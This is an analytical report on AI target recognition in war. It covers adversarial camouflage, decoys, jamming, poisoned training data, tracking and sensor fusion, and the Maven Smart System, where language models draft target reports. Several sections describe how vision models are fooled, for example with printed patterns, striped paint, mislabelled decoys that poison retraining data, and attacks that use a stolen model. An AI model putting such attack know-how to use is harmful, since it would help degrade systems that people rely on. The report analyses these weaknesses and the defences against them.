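Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue from these results that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to US forces than academic papers imply. Many papers assume that the attacker can edit image files, but an opponent who had broken into the network to do that could also do more destructive things there. A physical pattern has to work at distances and angles that the defender chooses. To be visible to a distant aircraft, it might have to be as large as a football field, which is too big for a moving vehicle. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that many published patterns are also conspicuous or need colours that are hard to make with real pigments and textiles.

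RAND also calculates that, at 30 frames per second, a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still expose a vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. This is too optimistic for the side running the detector, because it treats each frame as an independent trial. Successive frames show the same pattern from almost the same angle, so the pattern's failures are likely to come in long runs, with longer gaps between them.

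The argument about several sensors is stronger, because a pattern printed to fool a camera does not affect a radar image or an intercepted radio call. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable pattern on the hull of an uncrewed boat. The pattern made a small camera detector miss 18% of the boats it had found without the pattern, and a large one miss 23%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of both detectors. A detector of a different design, which the attacker had not used, missed only 5% to 8%. The pattern never made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless. Radar would still track the boat, and a radar track with no matching camera detection would raise an alert. However, each rate is based on only 33 to 37 images, and severe glare or spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

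More sensors help only if the software combines them well. RAND gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but its software reclassified her at least six times in under six seconds and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

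RAND found that crude methods could work better than sophisticated ones. In a test of software that identifies speakers in Mandarin recordings, a calculated attack that listeners could barely hear lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%. Plain static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison favours the crude methods because the calculated attack was designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification software. Even so, an opponent could disrupt the software without knowing anything about its model.

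RAND's study covers only attempts to hide objects with adversarial attacks and leaves decoys for later work, so its reassuring conclusion applies only to a narrow, technically demanding part of deception.

### Ordinary camouflage and decoys

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the targets are camouflaged. The figure comes from one developer, without a count of targets or a description of the test, and "capture" might mean finding a target or locking on to one that an operator has chosen. But Matviyuk has direct experience and had little commercial reason to understate what such software can do. He expected automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open.

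Researchers have few images to check such claims against. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of real photographs of military vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor. The researchers found camouflaged examples of only seven of their 15 vehicle types, and just 69 images with multi-spectral camouflage. Most are close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle is still plainly visible, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that a detector could find the same vehicle from the air.

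Some Russian camouflage now seems designed to confuse software. Euromaidan Press, in *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, described photographs of supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes and swirling patterns. Experts thought the paint was probably not meant to hide the trucks from people. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images a classifier was trained on. Painters can do this without access to the model if they guess which vehicles its developers have photographed. Humphreys also expected any one paint scheme to stop working once developers had retrained their models on thousands of striped trucks. The laboratory's follow-up, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), shows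 that the practice continued in July, but neither item reports how many trucks escaped detection.

Camouflage mainly reduces the number of targets a detector finds, while decoys mainly reduce the share of its reports that are correct. At the depot in the earlier example, the detector found 18 of the 20 launchers and raised about one false alarm. If camouflage halved its detection probability to 45%, it would find only nine launchers, leaving 11 hidden from the commander, but 90% of its reports would still be correct. If the opponent instead added 40 decoys, which the detector reported as often as real launchers, it would still find 18 launchers but would also report 36 decoys. Its precision would drop from 95% to 33%, and the decoys would use up analysts' time and the attacker's weapons.

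Both sides in Ukraine use decoys. SOFX (2026) reported that a Russian drone hit a full-scale mock-up of an F-16 at Kanatove airfield on 26 January 2026. Forces News' *The art of deception* describes a Russian strike on an inflatable copy of an M270 rocket launcher. Neither report mentions recognition software, and people may have picked both targets. But in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, airpower specialist Justin Bronk judged that Russia's painted aircraft were probably there to divert Ukrainian attack drones that use simple cameras to recognise aircraft shapes.

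An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that medium-fidelity decoys remain worthwhile against modern surveillance, partly because the surveying side has limited processing power and works in a contested radio spectrum. Some sensors may be unable to tell a decoy from a real target at all. The Associated Press' *Operation False Target* described a Russian factory making hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences. According to a summary in Ukrinform's *AP*, the decoys were indistinguishable from armed drones on radar, and a Ukrainian electronics expert estimated that they made up more than half of the drones sent against the country. Better recognition software cannot separate two objects with the same radar echo, so the defender needs another kind of sensor or more time than an air raid allows.

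### Jamming and lost links

Noise can hide a target from the threshold detector in the previous section without causing more false alarms. If a jammer added random noise resembling the clutter everywhere and raised the background tenfold, the threshold would rise with it, and the probability of detecting the vehicle in that example would fall from 81% on uniform ground to about 15%. The false-alarm probability would stay at one in a million, so an operator could not discover the jamming by counting false alarms, but could notice the brighter background.

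False echoes are harder to produce, because the opponent has to track the radar accurately. Zhang and colleagues at RAND point out that successful false echoes can deceive human analysts as well as software, so the opponent has no reason to design them for the software alone.

The Atlantic Council notes that satellite-navigation jamming and communications blackouts already shape combat in Ukraine. They weaken any system in which a drone sends video to a distant computer for analysis. If the link fails, the computer has nothing to analyse, and if navigation fails, two sightings of one truck may appear on the map as two trucks. Developers can reduce dependence on the link by running the recognition model on the drone, which can then use its camera to keep following a target after the link fails. The drones with image recognition that Bronk describes would work this way. Matviyuk says his company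 is developing more autonomous functions, although he does not give jamming as the reason.

Onboard processing has drawbacks. A small drone can carry only a small computer and battery, so its model may have to be simpler than one in a data centre. Shielding the electronics against attack adds cost and weight and shortens flights. An opponent who recovers a crashed drone may obtain the model and can then test camouflage against it. Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, who can see the target and send the command only while the link works.

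### Poisoned data and stolen models

There is much less public evidence of data poisoning in military systems than of decoys. The risk comes partly from the need to retrain models on new battlefield images, for example to recognise striped trucks, because the opponent controls much of what appears in those images. If an annotator labels an inflatable launcher as a real one, the next model will be trained to classify such decoys as real launchers, and the opponent will have corrupted the training data without entering a computer network.

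Zhang and colleagues at RAND see a benefit for the defender in deception, because each false detection provides an example for retraining. That is true only if someone finds out that the object was a decoy. A strike or a second sensor may reveal this, but many detections will never be checked in either way.

An attacker who stole the model could design an attack on it directly, without needing a substitute. In RAND's test, an attack with full access to the defender's model lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points more than a black-box attack did. The advantage might be larger against a military model trained on secret images, since an outsider would find those harder to imitate than a public collection of photographs.

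### Defences and their cost

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training set. When Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that warps radar images, adversarial training reduced its success rate against one network, ResNet, from 81.7% to 63.0%. Adding random noise to the input reduced it only to 79.7%, and compressing the image only to 78.6%. ResNet classified 98.3% of normal images correctly before adversarial training, but the researchers do not report its accuracy afterwards, so their results cannot show whether the added protection was worth any loss of accuracy on normal images.

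In its simple photograph test, RAND found drawbacks to two defences. Scrambling the pixels in a way the attacker could not copy made attacks much less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20%, because neural networks depend on patterns among neighbouring pixels. The second defence was to keep spare models and switch if an attacker stole the one in use. To make the models independent, RAND divided the training data among three of them, so each learned from less data. Under a black-box attack they got only 10% to 12% of images right, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

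Retraining a detector against a known trick can restore most of the precision it lost. When RAND simulated reflectors on vehicles in radar images, a detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after retraining with the reflectors. RAND did not report the retrained detector's score on scenes without reflectors, so it is unknown whether retraining made it worse there. The reflectors were also so bright that ordinary image-processing software could have spotted them and prompted a closer look.

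Checking one sensor against another does not change the recognition model or make it less accurate, but it does create more work. In the boat study, a radar track with no matching camera detection would reveal a boat that the camera had missed because of a pattern on its hull, but it would also raise an alert when spray had caused the camera to miss an ordinary boat. Red-team tests, in which specialists attack their own side's system, take time too, but do not reduce the model's accuracy. They can also correct exaggerated claims about attacks. RAND's researchers could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers had shown only the best examples.

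The value of these defences depends on how soon someone notices an attack. RAND estimates that updating the software can take hours and training its users can take weeks, but finding the problem may depend on luck and how often analysts make spot checks. Analysts can investigate a false report, but a successfully hidden launcher produces no report, so someone has to look for it in images the software has marked as empty.

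## Combining sensors and following targets over time

A detector may miss a launcher in one image but find it in the next, or a different kind of sensor may pick it up. Tracking software links detections made at different times, and fusion software combines reports from different sensors. Both can produce good results from mediocre detectors, but they can also attach a report to the wrong vehicle or count the same evidence twice.

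### The tracking loop

A track is a running estimate of where one object is and how fast it is moving, with a margin of error. Whenever new detections arrive, the software goes through four steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be by now, and widens the margin of error because the object may have braked or turned.
2. It matches the new detections to the tracks, ignoring any that lie too far from a predicted position.
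3. It updates each matched track by moving the estimate towards the detection.
4. It starts a provisional track for each unmatched detection and drops any track that has gone too long without a match.

The classic tool for predicting and updating is the Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction against the detection according to how accurate each usually is:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (detection − prediction), with *K* = *p*² / (*p*² + *s*²)

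Here *p* is the typical error of the prediction and *s* is that of the sensor. Suppose the software predicts that the launcher is at kilometre 11.0 of a road, with a typical error of 100 metres, and a drone with a typical error of 50 metres detects it at kilometre 11.2. *K* is then 0.8, and the new estimate is kilometre 11.16. Its typical error is about 45 metres, smaller than the error of either the prediction or the drone.

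The calculation is valid only if the drone saw the launcher. If it saw a different lorry, the stated error would still shrink to 45 metres, and the software would report a wrong position with more confidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025) treats matching sightings to targets, which engineers call data association, as the cornerstone of traditional tracking.

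### Crowded roads and gaps in coverage

*State Estimation* (2026) describes matching detections to tracks as trivial when there is one object to follow and hardly any chance of a false detection. With more objects, the number of possible pairings grows quickly. Five tracks and five detections can pair up in 120 ways, and ten of each in about 3.6 million, before the software allows for missed vehicles and false alarms. Each new image multiplies the number of possible histories.

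One shortcut, called global nearest neighbour in *Variational PMB filter via coordinate descent Kullback-Leibler divergence minimisation* (2026), is to keep only the most likely set of matches at each step. Suppose the launcher is about to overtake a lorry when both disappear under a row of trees. The launcher brakes, so the lorry comes out first, where the software had predicted the launcher would be. The software swaps the two identities and follows the lorry as if it were the launcher. Later detections fit the swapped tracks well, so the mistake can't be detected from the positions alone.

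Joint probabilistic data association, as *State Estimation* explains, updates a track with an average of all the detections that might belong to it, weighted by their probabilities. If two vehicles are equally likely to be the launcher, the estimate lands halfway between them, where there may be no vehicle. A multiple-hypothesis tracker instead keeps several sets of matches and uses later detections to choose among them, which takes more computing.

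Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend keeping an internal model of the scene, much as such a tracker does, and matching new detections to it regardless of the class the recognition software assigns them. In the Uber crash, the car's software lost the pedestrian's track each time it reclassified them, and it treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed. US accident investigators reported that the revised system would have prevented the collision.

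Gaps in coverage make matching harder even on quiet roads. A truck that can drive at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within about 1.4 square kilometres after one minute. After forty minutes, the interval between the satellite image and the drone film in the first example, the area is about 2,200 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, but the software may still have to choose among hundreds of similar vehicles. Recognition networks can help by comparing a vehicle's appearance before and after the gap, but only if it looks different from the others. The software could assign a real launcher's track to a decoy parked along the route.

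### Where learned models help

Neural networks have so far supplemented classical filters more than they have replaced them. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) describes a typical combination. A transformer, a neural network that weighs the parts of its input against one another, detects targets among the spikes of sea clutter, and a classical filter tracks them. The network's scores also help determine where the filter starts new tracks. The combination outperformed the other methods in every scenario its developers tried, but they left closely spaced targets, where swaps are most likely, to future work. They also left open whether a transformer could match detections to tracks.

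Other researchers have trained networks to handle more of the tracking loop. *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (2026) cites TrackFormer and MOTR, two transformers from 2022 that jointly learn to detect and follow objects in video. Compared with continuous video, a single satellite pass followed by a drone forty minutes later gives such a network far fewer chances to keep track of an object. Labelled examples of launchers reappearing after such gaps are also likely to be scarce.

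An ordinary tracker receives only echoes strong enough to pass a detection threshold. Track-before-detect methods skip the threshold and look for weak echoes that move like a vehicle over several images. *Association-Based Track-Before-Detect with Object Contribution Probabilities* (2025) describes filters that also maintain an estimate of undetected objects. Track-before-detect could help against camouflage that weakens an echo, although the computing required can grow exponentially.

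### Combining independent sensors

Bayes' rule is easiest to use for fusion in the form of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A sensor's likelihood ratio is its detection probability divided by its false-alarm probability, *d*/*f*. If the sensors' errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

odds after the reports = odds before × *d*₁/*f*₁ × *d*₂/*f*₂

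In the region with 20 launchers and 100,000 other vehicles, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher start at 1 to 5,000. The detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.01, or 90. One report raises the odds to 0.018, which matches the earlier precision of about 1.8%. A matching report from a second, equally good sensor multiplies the odds by 90 again, to 1.62, or a probability of 62%. A third would raise the probability above 99%.

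The absence of a report can also be evidence. If the second sensor looked at the vehicle and reported nothing, its likelihood ratio would be (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), or about 0.1, and the probability would fall from 1.8% to 0.2%. But if trees blocked its view, the probability would stay at 1.8%, so the software has to account for what each sensor could have seen.

But if a commander acts only when both sensors report a launcher, the pair will find 81% of launchers instead of 90%.

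### Errors that sensors share

Independence here refers to errors. Two good sensors will naturally agree when a launcher is present, but one sensor's false alarm should make a false alarm from the other no more likely. Even a small departure from this has a large effect. Let each sensor have a false-alarm probability *f* of 10^−3. If they are independent, both raise a false alarm in one case in a million, 10^−6. Now suppose that a share *c* of each sensor's false alarms, just 1%, comes from a cause that sets off both at once:

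joint false-alarm probability = *c* × *f* + ((1 − *c*) × *f*)² ≈ 10^−5 + 10^−6 = 1.1 × 10^−5

This is eleven times the figure for independent sensors. Adding a third sensor would hardly help if the same cause also affected it. The joint probability would stay at about 10^−5, instead of falling to 10^−9 as it would with three independent sensors.

The shared cause of false alarms matters more when targets are rarer. If one object in a million is a launcher and each sensor detects 90% of launchers, an object flagged by two independent sensors has a 45% chance of being a launcher. With the shared cause, the chance falls to 7%.

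Ordinary tests can easily miss the problem. In 100,000 scenes without a launcher, each sensor would raise about 100 false alarms, and the pair would share about one. Even independent sensors would have a 10% chance of sharing at least one, so a single shared false alarm would prove little. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes directly.

Two networks trained on the same images can fail on the same objects. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for cases such as several banks rejecting the same loan applicant. If a rare type makes up a fraction *p* of all cases, a random sample of *n* cases contains none of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and every model trained on that sample may then fail on it. For a launcher variant that makes up one vehicle in a thousand, the probability is 37% with 1,000 training images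 and 0.7% with 5,000. The variant is much more likely to be missing from the training images if an opponent keeps it under cover until a war.

Retraining on the same images with a different random starting point cannot fill such a gap. Separate training sets would make the models' errors independent, but each model would have fewer images to train on, as with RAND's spare models.

*Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used medical images to test how sharing a pretrained network affects models' scores. The researchers trained small additional layers on top of each of 11 public networks to outline polyps, tumours and other structures. When two models used the same pretrained network, or closely related versions from one release, their scores across images had correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, compared with 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs.

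Choi and colleagues then assembled groups of four models built on different networks and calculated how many independent models each group was worth:

effective number = *M* / (1 + (*M* − 1) × *r*)

*M* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their failures. Across the five tasks, four models were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones on average. Retraining the pretrained networks themselves did not reliably increase this effective number. The researchers counted roughly the worst third of results as failures, so the figures do not apply directly to rare false alarms. But a correlation of only 0.01 would produce the elevenfold increase calculated above, and an effective number of 1.56 implies a correlation of about 0.5.

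Language models that summarise or check reports also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A second language model is therefore a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests, though the study used exam questions, not intelligence reports.

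**Databases, clocks and navigation.** Two analysts who look up a building in the same outdated database will both misidentify it, even if their sensors are different. Similarly, if a false satellite navigation signal shifts two drones' estimated positions by 300 metres in the same direction, their reports of a launcher's location will agree but both be wrong. A shared clock error can make software match detections from different moments. Even US missile-warning satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles, can depend on the same clock, network or database.

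**One report counted twice.** Suppose a drone sends its detection to an army headquarters and an air force headquarters, and both forward it to a fusion centre. If the centre's software treats the two messages as independent, it multiplies the odds by 90 twice instead of once and calculates a probability of 62% instead of 1.8%, as if a second sensor had confirmed the launcher. Successive video frames of one decoy can cause the same error.

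Systems can avoid counting a detection twice by giving it an identifier that stays with it in every later message. A person or language model summarising those messages can leave the identifier out. If it is unknown how much information two position estimates share, the software can combine them using covariance intersection, a cautious way of averaging. Two independent estimates with errors of 100 metres would normally combine into one with an error of 71 metres. Covariance intersection keeps the stated error at 100 metres, which wastes information if the estimates are independent but never counts a report twice.

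### When one sensor is missing or wrong

Some fusion networks combine two images inside a single model instead of multiplying separate likelihood ratios. This works well when both images are available. For *M4-SAR*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) assembled 112,174 pairs of optical and radar satellite images showing bridges, harbours, oil tanks and other fixed objects. YOLOv11, a common detector, reached an average precision of 71.3% when trained on radar images alone and 79.2% when trained on optical images alone. Their fusion network reached 85.7%.

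*Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset to test what happens when one image is missing. The table compares the average precision (%) of CFT, a fusion network, with that of the single-sensor detector.

| Detector | Both images | Radar only | Optical only |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, trained on one sensor | – | 71.3 | 79.2 |
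| CFT, trained on complete pairs | 87.6 | 17.9 | 35.3 |
| CFT, one image sometimes withheld in training | 74.6 | 22.4 | 42.8 |
| CFT, one image sometimes withheld, with a router | 87.8 | 31.7 | 57.3 |

Without the optical image, CFT did far worse than a detector trained on radar alone. Withholding images during training helped a little but reduced accuracy on complete pairs. The team then added a router, a small network that can reduce either sensor's contribution before the model combines the two. This restored accuracy on complete pairs and helped more with missing images, but CFT still fell well short of the single-sensor detector. The two teams trained their models differently, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 40 percentage points is too large to ignore. A simple precaution would be to keep a separate detector for each sensor and switch to it when the other sensor fails.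 On a second dataset, which contained only oil tanks, the router did much better, raising CFT's radar-only score from 41.5% to 79.2%.

In *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a gentler decline. On one dataset, CFT's score fell from 79.0% with complete pairs to 52.6% when every pair lacked one image, while the score of the team's own network fell from 79.6% to 61.8%. However, the team trained a separate model for each level of missing data and tested it at that level. A force at war cannot know in advance how often clouds, jamming or losses will deprive it of a sensor.

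Zhao and colleagues also tried generating the missing image from the remaining one, which raised their network's score from 61.8% to 64.8%. But an optical image generated from radar data contains no new observation of the ground. If the system later presented it as optical confirmation, it would be counting the same radar data twice.

A degraded image lowered scores less than a missing one. CFT scored 65.2% with artificial cloud over the optical image and 74.8% with extra noise in the radar image, and the router raised these scores to 77.6% and 80.6%. Among models trained with some images withheld, CFT did worse with two intact images than with one of them alone in 21.4% of cases, and the router reduced this to 12.8%. One likely reason is that paired images do not line up exactly, because they can be up to ten days apart.

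Of these experiments, the Tianjin team's came closest to testing a deceptive sensor, by shifting the radar image sideways without altering its content. A 16-pixel shift cut a simple fusion network's score from 58.2% to 43.2%. With a router, the score fell from 64.1% to 53.8%, and the router halved the radar's contribution. But a shifted image is misaligned with the optical one everywhere, while a good decoy changes only one spot and may look right to both sensors. The router's success is therefore weak evidence that it would resist deception.

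### Central or on-board processing

If every sensor sends its raw data to one centre, the software there can compare all possible matches, notice duplicate reports and use large models. This arrangement needs a fast, dependable link. A radar image of 100 million cells, at one byte per cell, takes more than 13 minutes to send at one megabit per second. A 100-byte message with a track's position, speed, error and identifier takes less than a millisecond at the same rate.

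Processing data on board lets a drone or aircraft send short track messages and keep tracking a launcher when jamming cuts the link. While the link is down, the centre can only predict where the launcher has gone, with a margin of error that grows by the minute, and the drone cannot check its detections against the satellite's. If two launchers cross paths, the drone may mistake one for the other, and a short track message will not include the images the centre would need to discover the error.

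Reconnecting brings back the problem of double counting. Suppose the centre sent the drone to a place where a satellite had seen the launcher, and the drone used that report to start its track. When the link returns, the drone's estimate includes the satellite report, which the centre already has. The drone should therefore send only what it has observed since the last contact, or the centre should combine the two estimates cautiously.

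A mixed arrangement can limit these losses. The drone tracks targets itself and sends short messages, adding small image cut-outs when a match is doubtful. It stores the full images until it has a better link. This suits a force that expects frequent interruptions, while a fixed radar with a buried cable gains more from sending all its data to the centre.

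## How AI shortens the path from detection to order

After tracking software has pinpointed a launcher, people still have to confirm what it is, choose a weapon and send an order. In many American operations centres, analysts do this by reading information off one system and typing it into another. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, calls this "swivel chair" analysis. Maven Smart System replaces much of it with a single shared map.

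Drew Cukor, the first chief of Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### One target through Maven Smart System

Suppose the launcher is in the Middle East, where US Central Command runs American operations. In 2024 the command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, which cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports arrive in different formats, and Maven puts them on one map.

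A vision model searches the drone video and draws a yellow box around the launcher. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas the military has declared off limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The article draws on public demonstrations by Palantir, which builds the platform.

An analyst checks the image and confirms or rejects the label. A correctly labelled launcher becomes a target only after further steps. In *Scarlet Dragon*, the US Army exercises in which soldiers and engineers developed the platform, staff also had to determine the object's location, decide whether they could lawfully attack it and rank it against other targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes these steps, based on interviews and a development exercise that Probasco's team watched in June 2023.

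The software then ranks the aircraft, missiles and artillery that could hit the launcher. It compares their distance, time to strike and fuel needs. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* also lists munition type and the position of friendly troops as factors. The ranking depends on accurate records, so if a unit has moved without reporting its new position, the software can rank the wrong weapon first.

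The request goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision to strike. If the commander approves, the platform can pass the order directly to the weapon's control system. According to Sandboxx, the platform first sent such an order to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test, and it had been used with the Army's artillery software in real operations by 2023.

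If a sensor is available after the strike, analysts examine new images and store a damage assessment in the same system. The images may also show that the launcher was a decoy.

### Three kinds of software under one name

People use "Maven" for several things. The vision models come from NGA Maven, a programme of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) distinguishes this programme from Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays the models' detections beside other intelligence. Language models were later added to the platform through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform.

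Vision models reduce the time people spend searching images. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its imagery. The data platform reduces manual copying between systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Putting several feeds on one map, or sending a form to the next person for approval, may not require an AI model.

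The platform can give a language model a list of the vision model's detections, with their times, places and classes, so that an analyst can ask about them in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at NGA, told Manson that such models could find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They could also help analysts interpret an opponent's intentions and develop courses of action. For example, if the list shows launchers beside the same barn on three nights, the model might flag the barn as a possible hiding place. But if two of those launchers were misidentified lorries, the pattern would be false, and a well-written summary could make the mistake harder to notice.

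According to CSIS, Palantir's documents describe tools for analysing uploaded files and building assistants for particular jobs. Another tool uses a language model to search the disclosure rules, helping staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an assistant proposed courses of action and helped carry a plan forward, but CSIS notes that the demonstration showed capabilities planned for the future.

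According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, people familiar with current use told the BBC that data from satellite images and drone video went to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and to other models. They said the models helped identify possible military targets and write one-page reports for superiors. A language model can therefore influence both which objects staff consider and what a commander reads about them, even though a person approves the strike.

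### Where the speed figures come from

The best-known figures for Maven come from exercises, officials and Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's statement that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on American television that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

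| Claim | What it measures | Origin | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 data sources in 2024 | Amount of input | Manson's book, cited by CSIS | Central Command's operations |
| About 20 people match a 2003 cell of more than 2,000 | Staff needed | Probasco | Exercises |
| From sensing to attack in minutes instead of hours | Elapsed time | NGA's director | One exercise |
| Ten times as many targets in 24 hours | Output | Central Command, reported by GAO | Central Command's area |
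| Targeting five times faster with language models | Speed | Anonymous NGA official in Manson's book | Not stated |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours | Output | CSIS | Iran war |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Output | Pentagon AI chief | Iran war |
| 1,000 strikes planned by one person in four hours | Staff and elapsed time | Palantir | Not stated |

None of these figures measures the quality of decisions. They leave out how many targets were correctly labelled, how many proposed attacks staff rightly rejected and how old the information was when a weapon hit. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but cites no measurement of rigour.

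The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 has the clearest origin. The larger group supported the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The smaller group belonged to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and worked in exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco does not define the performance the two groups had in common or give figures for it. The headcounts may not be comparable either, since the 2,000 seem to include supporting staff, while the 20 leave out the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped build the system. An exercise also cannot reproduce everything that slowed the 2003 cell, which faced a real opponent.

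NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, repeated the comparison in May 2025, adding that the small team had matched "and even exceed[ed]" the old one. A Palantir architect later made the same comparison, citing statistics he had seen. All of these statements may go back to the same exercises, so they don't count as three separate confirmations.

The meaning of another figure changed as people repeated it. In 2024 Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. Whitworth still described this as a goal in 2025. By March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, he was saying that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A machine may well produce recommendations at that rate, but making 1,000 sound decisions an hour is much harder.

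The wartime totals come from real operations, but they do not isolate Maven's contribution, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles, crews and planning time. Staff can prepare targets for the first day of a war weeks ahead, whereas they have to take a launcher that appears on the third day through the whole process immediately. If the United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, Stanley's total implies an average of about 325 a day over the other 37 days. The first-day figure may not be a count of strikes, however, since CSIS writes of targets struck and Tom's Hardware of targets processed.

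"Tenfold" has at least three meanings in these accounts. CSIS uses it to compare the first day of strikes with what was possible before Maven. The anonymous NGA official applied it to the effect of computer vision on targeting speed, then claimed a further fivefold gain from language models. Central Command became able to identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day, an increase GAO attributes to better data sharing and processing. Multiplying the official's two figures to get a fiftyfold gain would make sense only if both referred to the same work, and nobody has published the timings that would show this.

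The exercises provide some evidence on quality. Soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, and they worked with developers to improve one that had performed worse in changing weather. A contractor tested the software continuously, but Probasco gives no results from those tests. The soldiers' response is encouraging, but it depended on them noticing the problem, which becomes harder as the number of detections grows.

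### How much time the whole process saves

Suppose that finding the launcher takes 60 minutes and collecting the other information about it takes another 60. An analyst then needs 20 minutes to validate the target, a planner 20 minutes to choose a weapon, and a commander 20 minutes to approve the attack and send the order. If AI makes the first two steps ten times faster, the total falls from 180 minutes to 72.

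| | Find | Collect | Validate | Choose weapon | Approve and order | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| First two steps ten times faster | 6 | 6 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 72 |
| First two steps fifty times faster | 1.2 | 1.2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 62.4 |
| All steps ten times faster | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

The process is now 2.5 times faster, not ten. The three human steps took a third of the time before and now take 60 of the 72 minutes, or 83%. Even if the first two steps took no time at all, the gain could not exceed three. Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law:

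gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the software speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. In the example, *p* is two-thirds and *s* is ten. If *p* were Cukor's 97%, a tenfold speed-up would make the whole process almost eight times faster. But his estimate covers only analysts' work, not the time a commander needs.

To make the whole process ten times faster, the staff would have to validate the target, choose a weapon and approve the attack in two minutes each. To make it fifty times faster, they would have 24 seconds for each step. They may have spent some of the original 20 minutes per step filling in forms, finding a telephone number or waiting for a colleague, and software can remove those delays without any loss of judgement. After that, saving more time means giving each decision less thought or having fewer people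 check it.

The same limit applies when many targets arrive together. An analyst who needs 20 minutes to validate each target can handle three an hour. If a faster detector supplies 30 an hour, 27 will be waiting after the first hour. The force can add analysts, shorten the checks or leave some detections unexamined. A cell of 20 people making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision for validation, weapon choice and approval combined.

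Officers of the 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and might reach 5,000 a day with advanced AI tools, or one target every 17 seconds around the clock. GAO does not report how large the future team would be or how much checking each target would receive.

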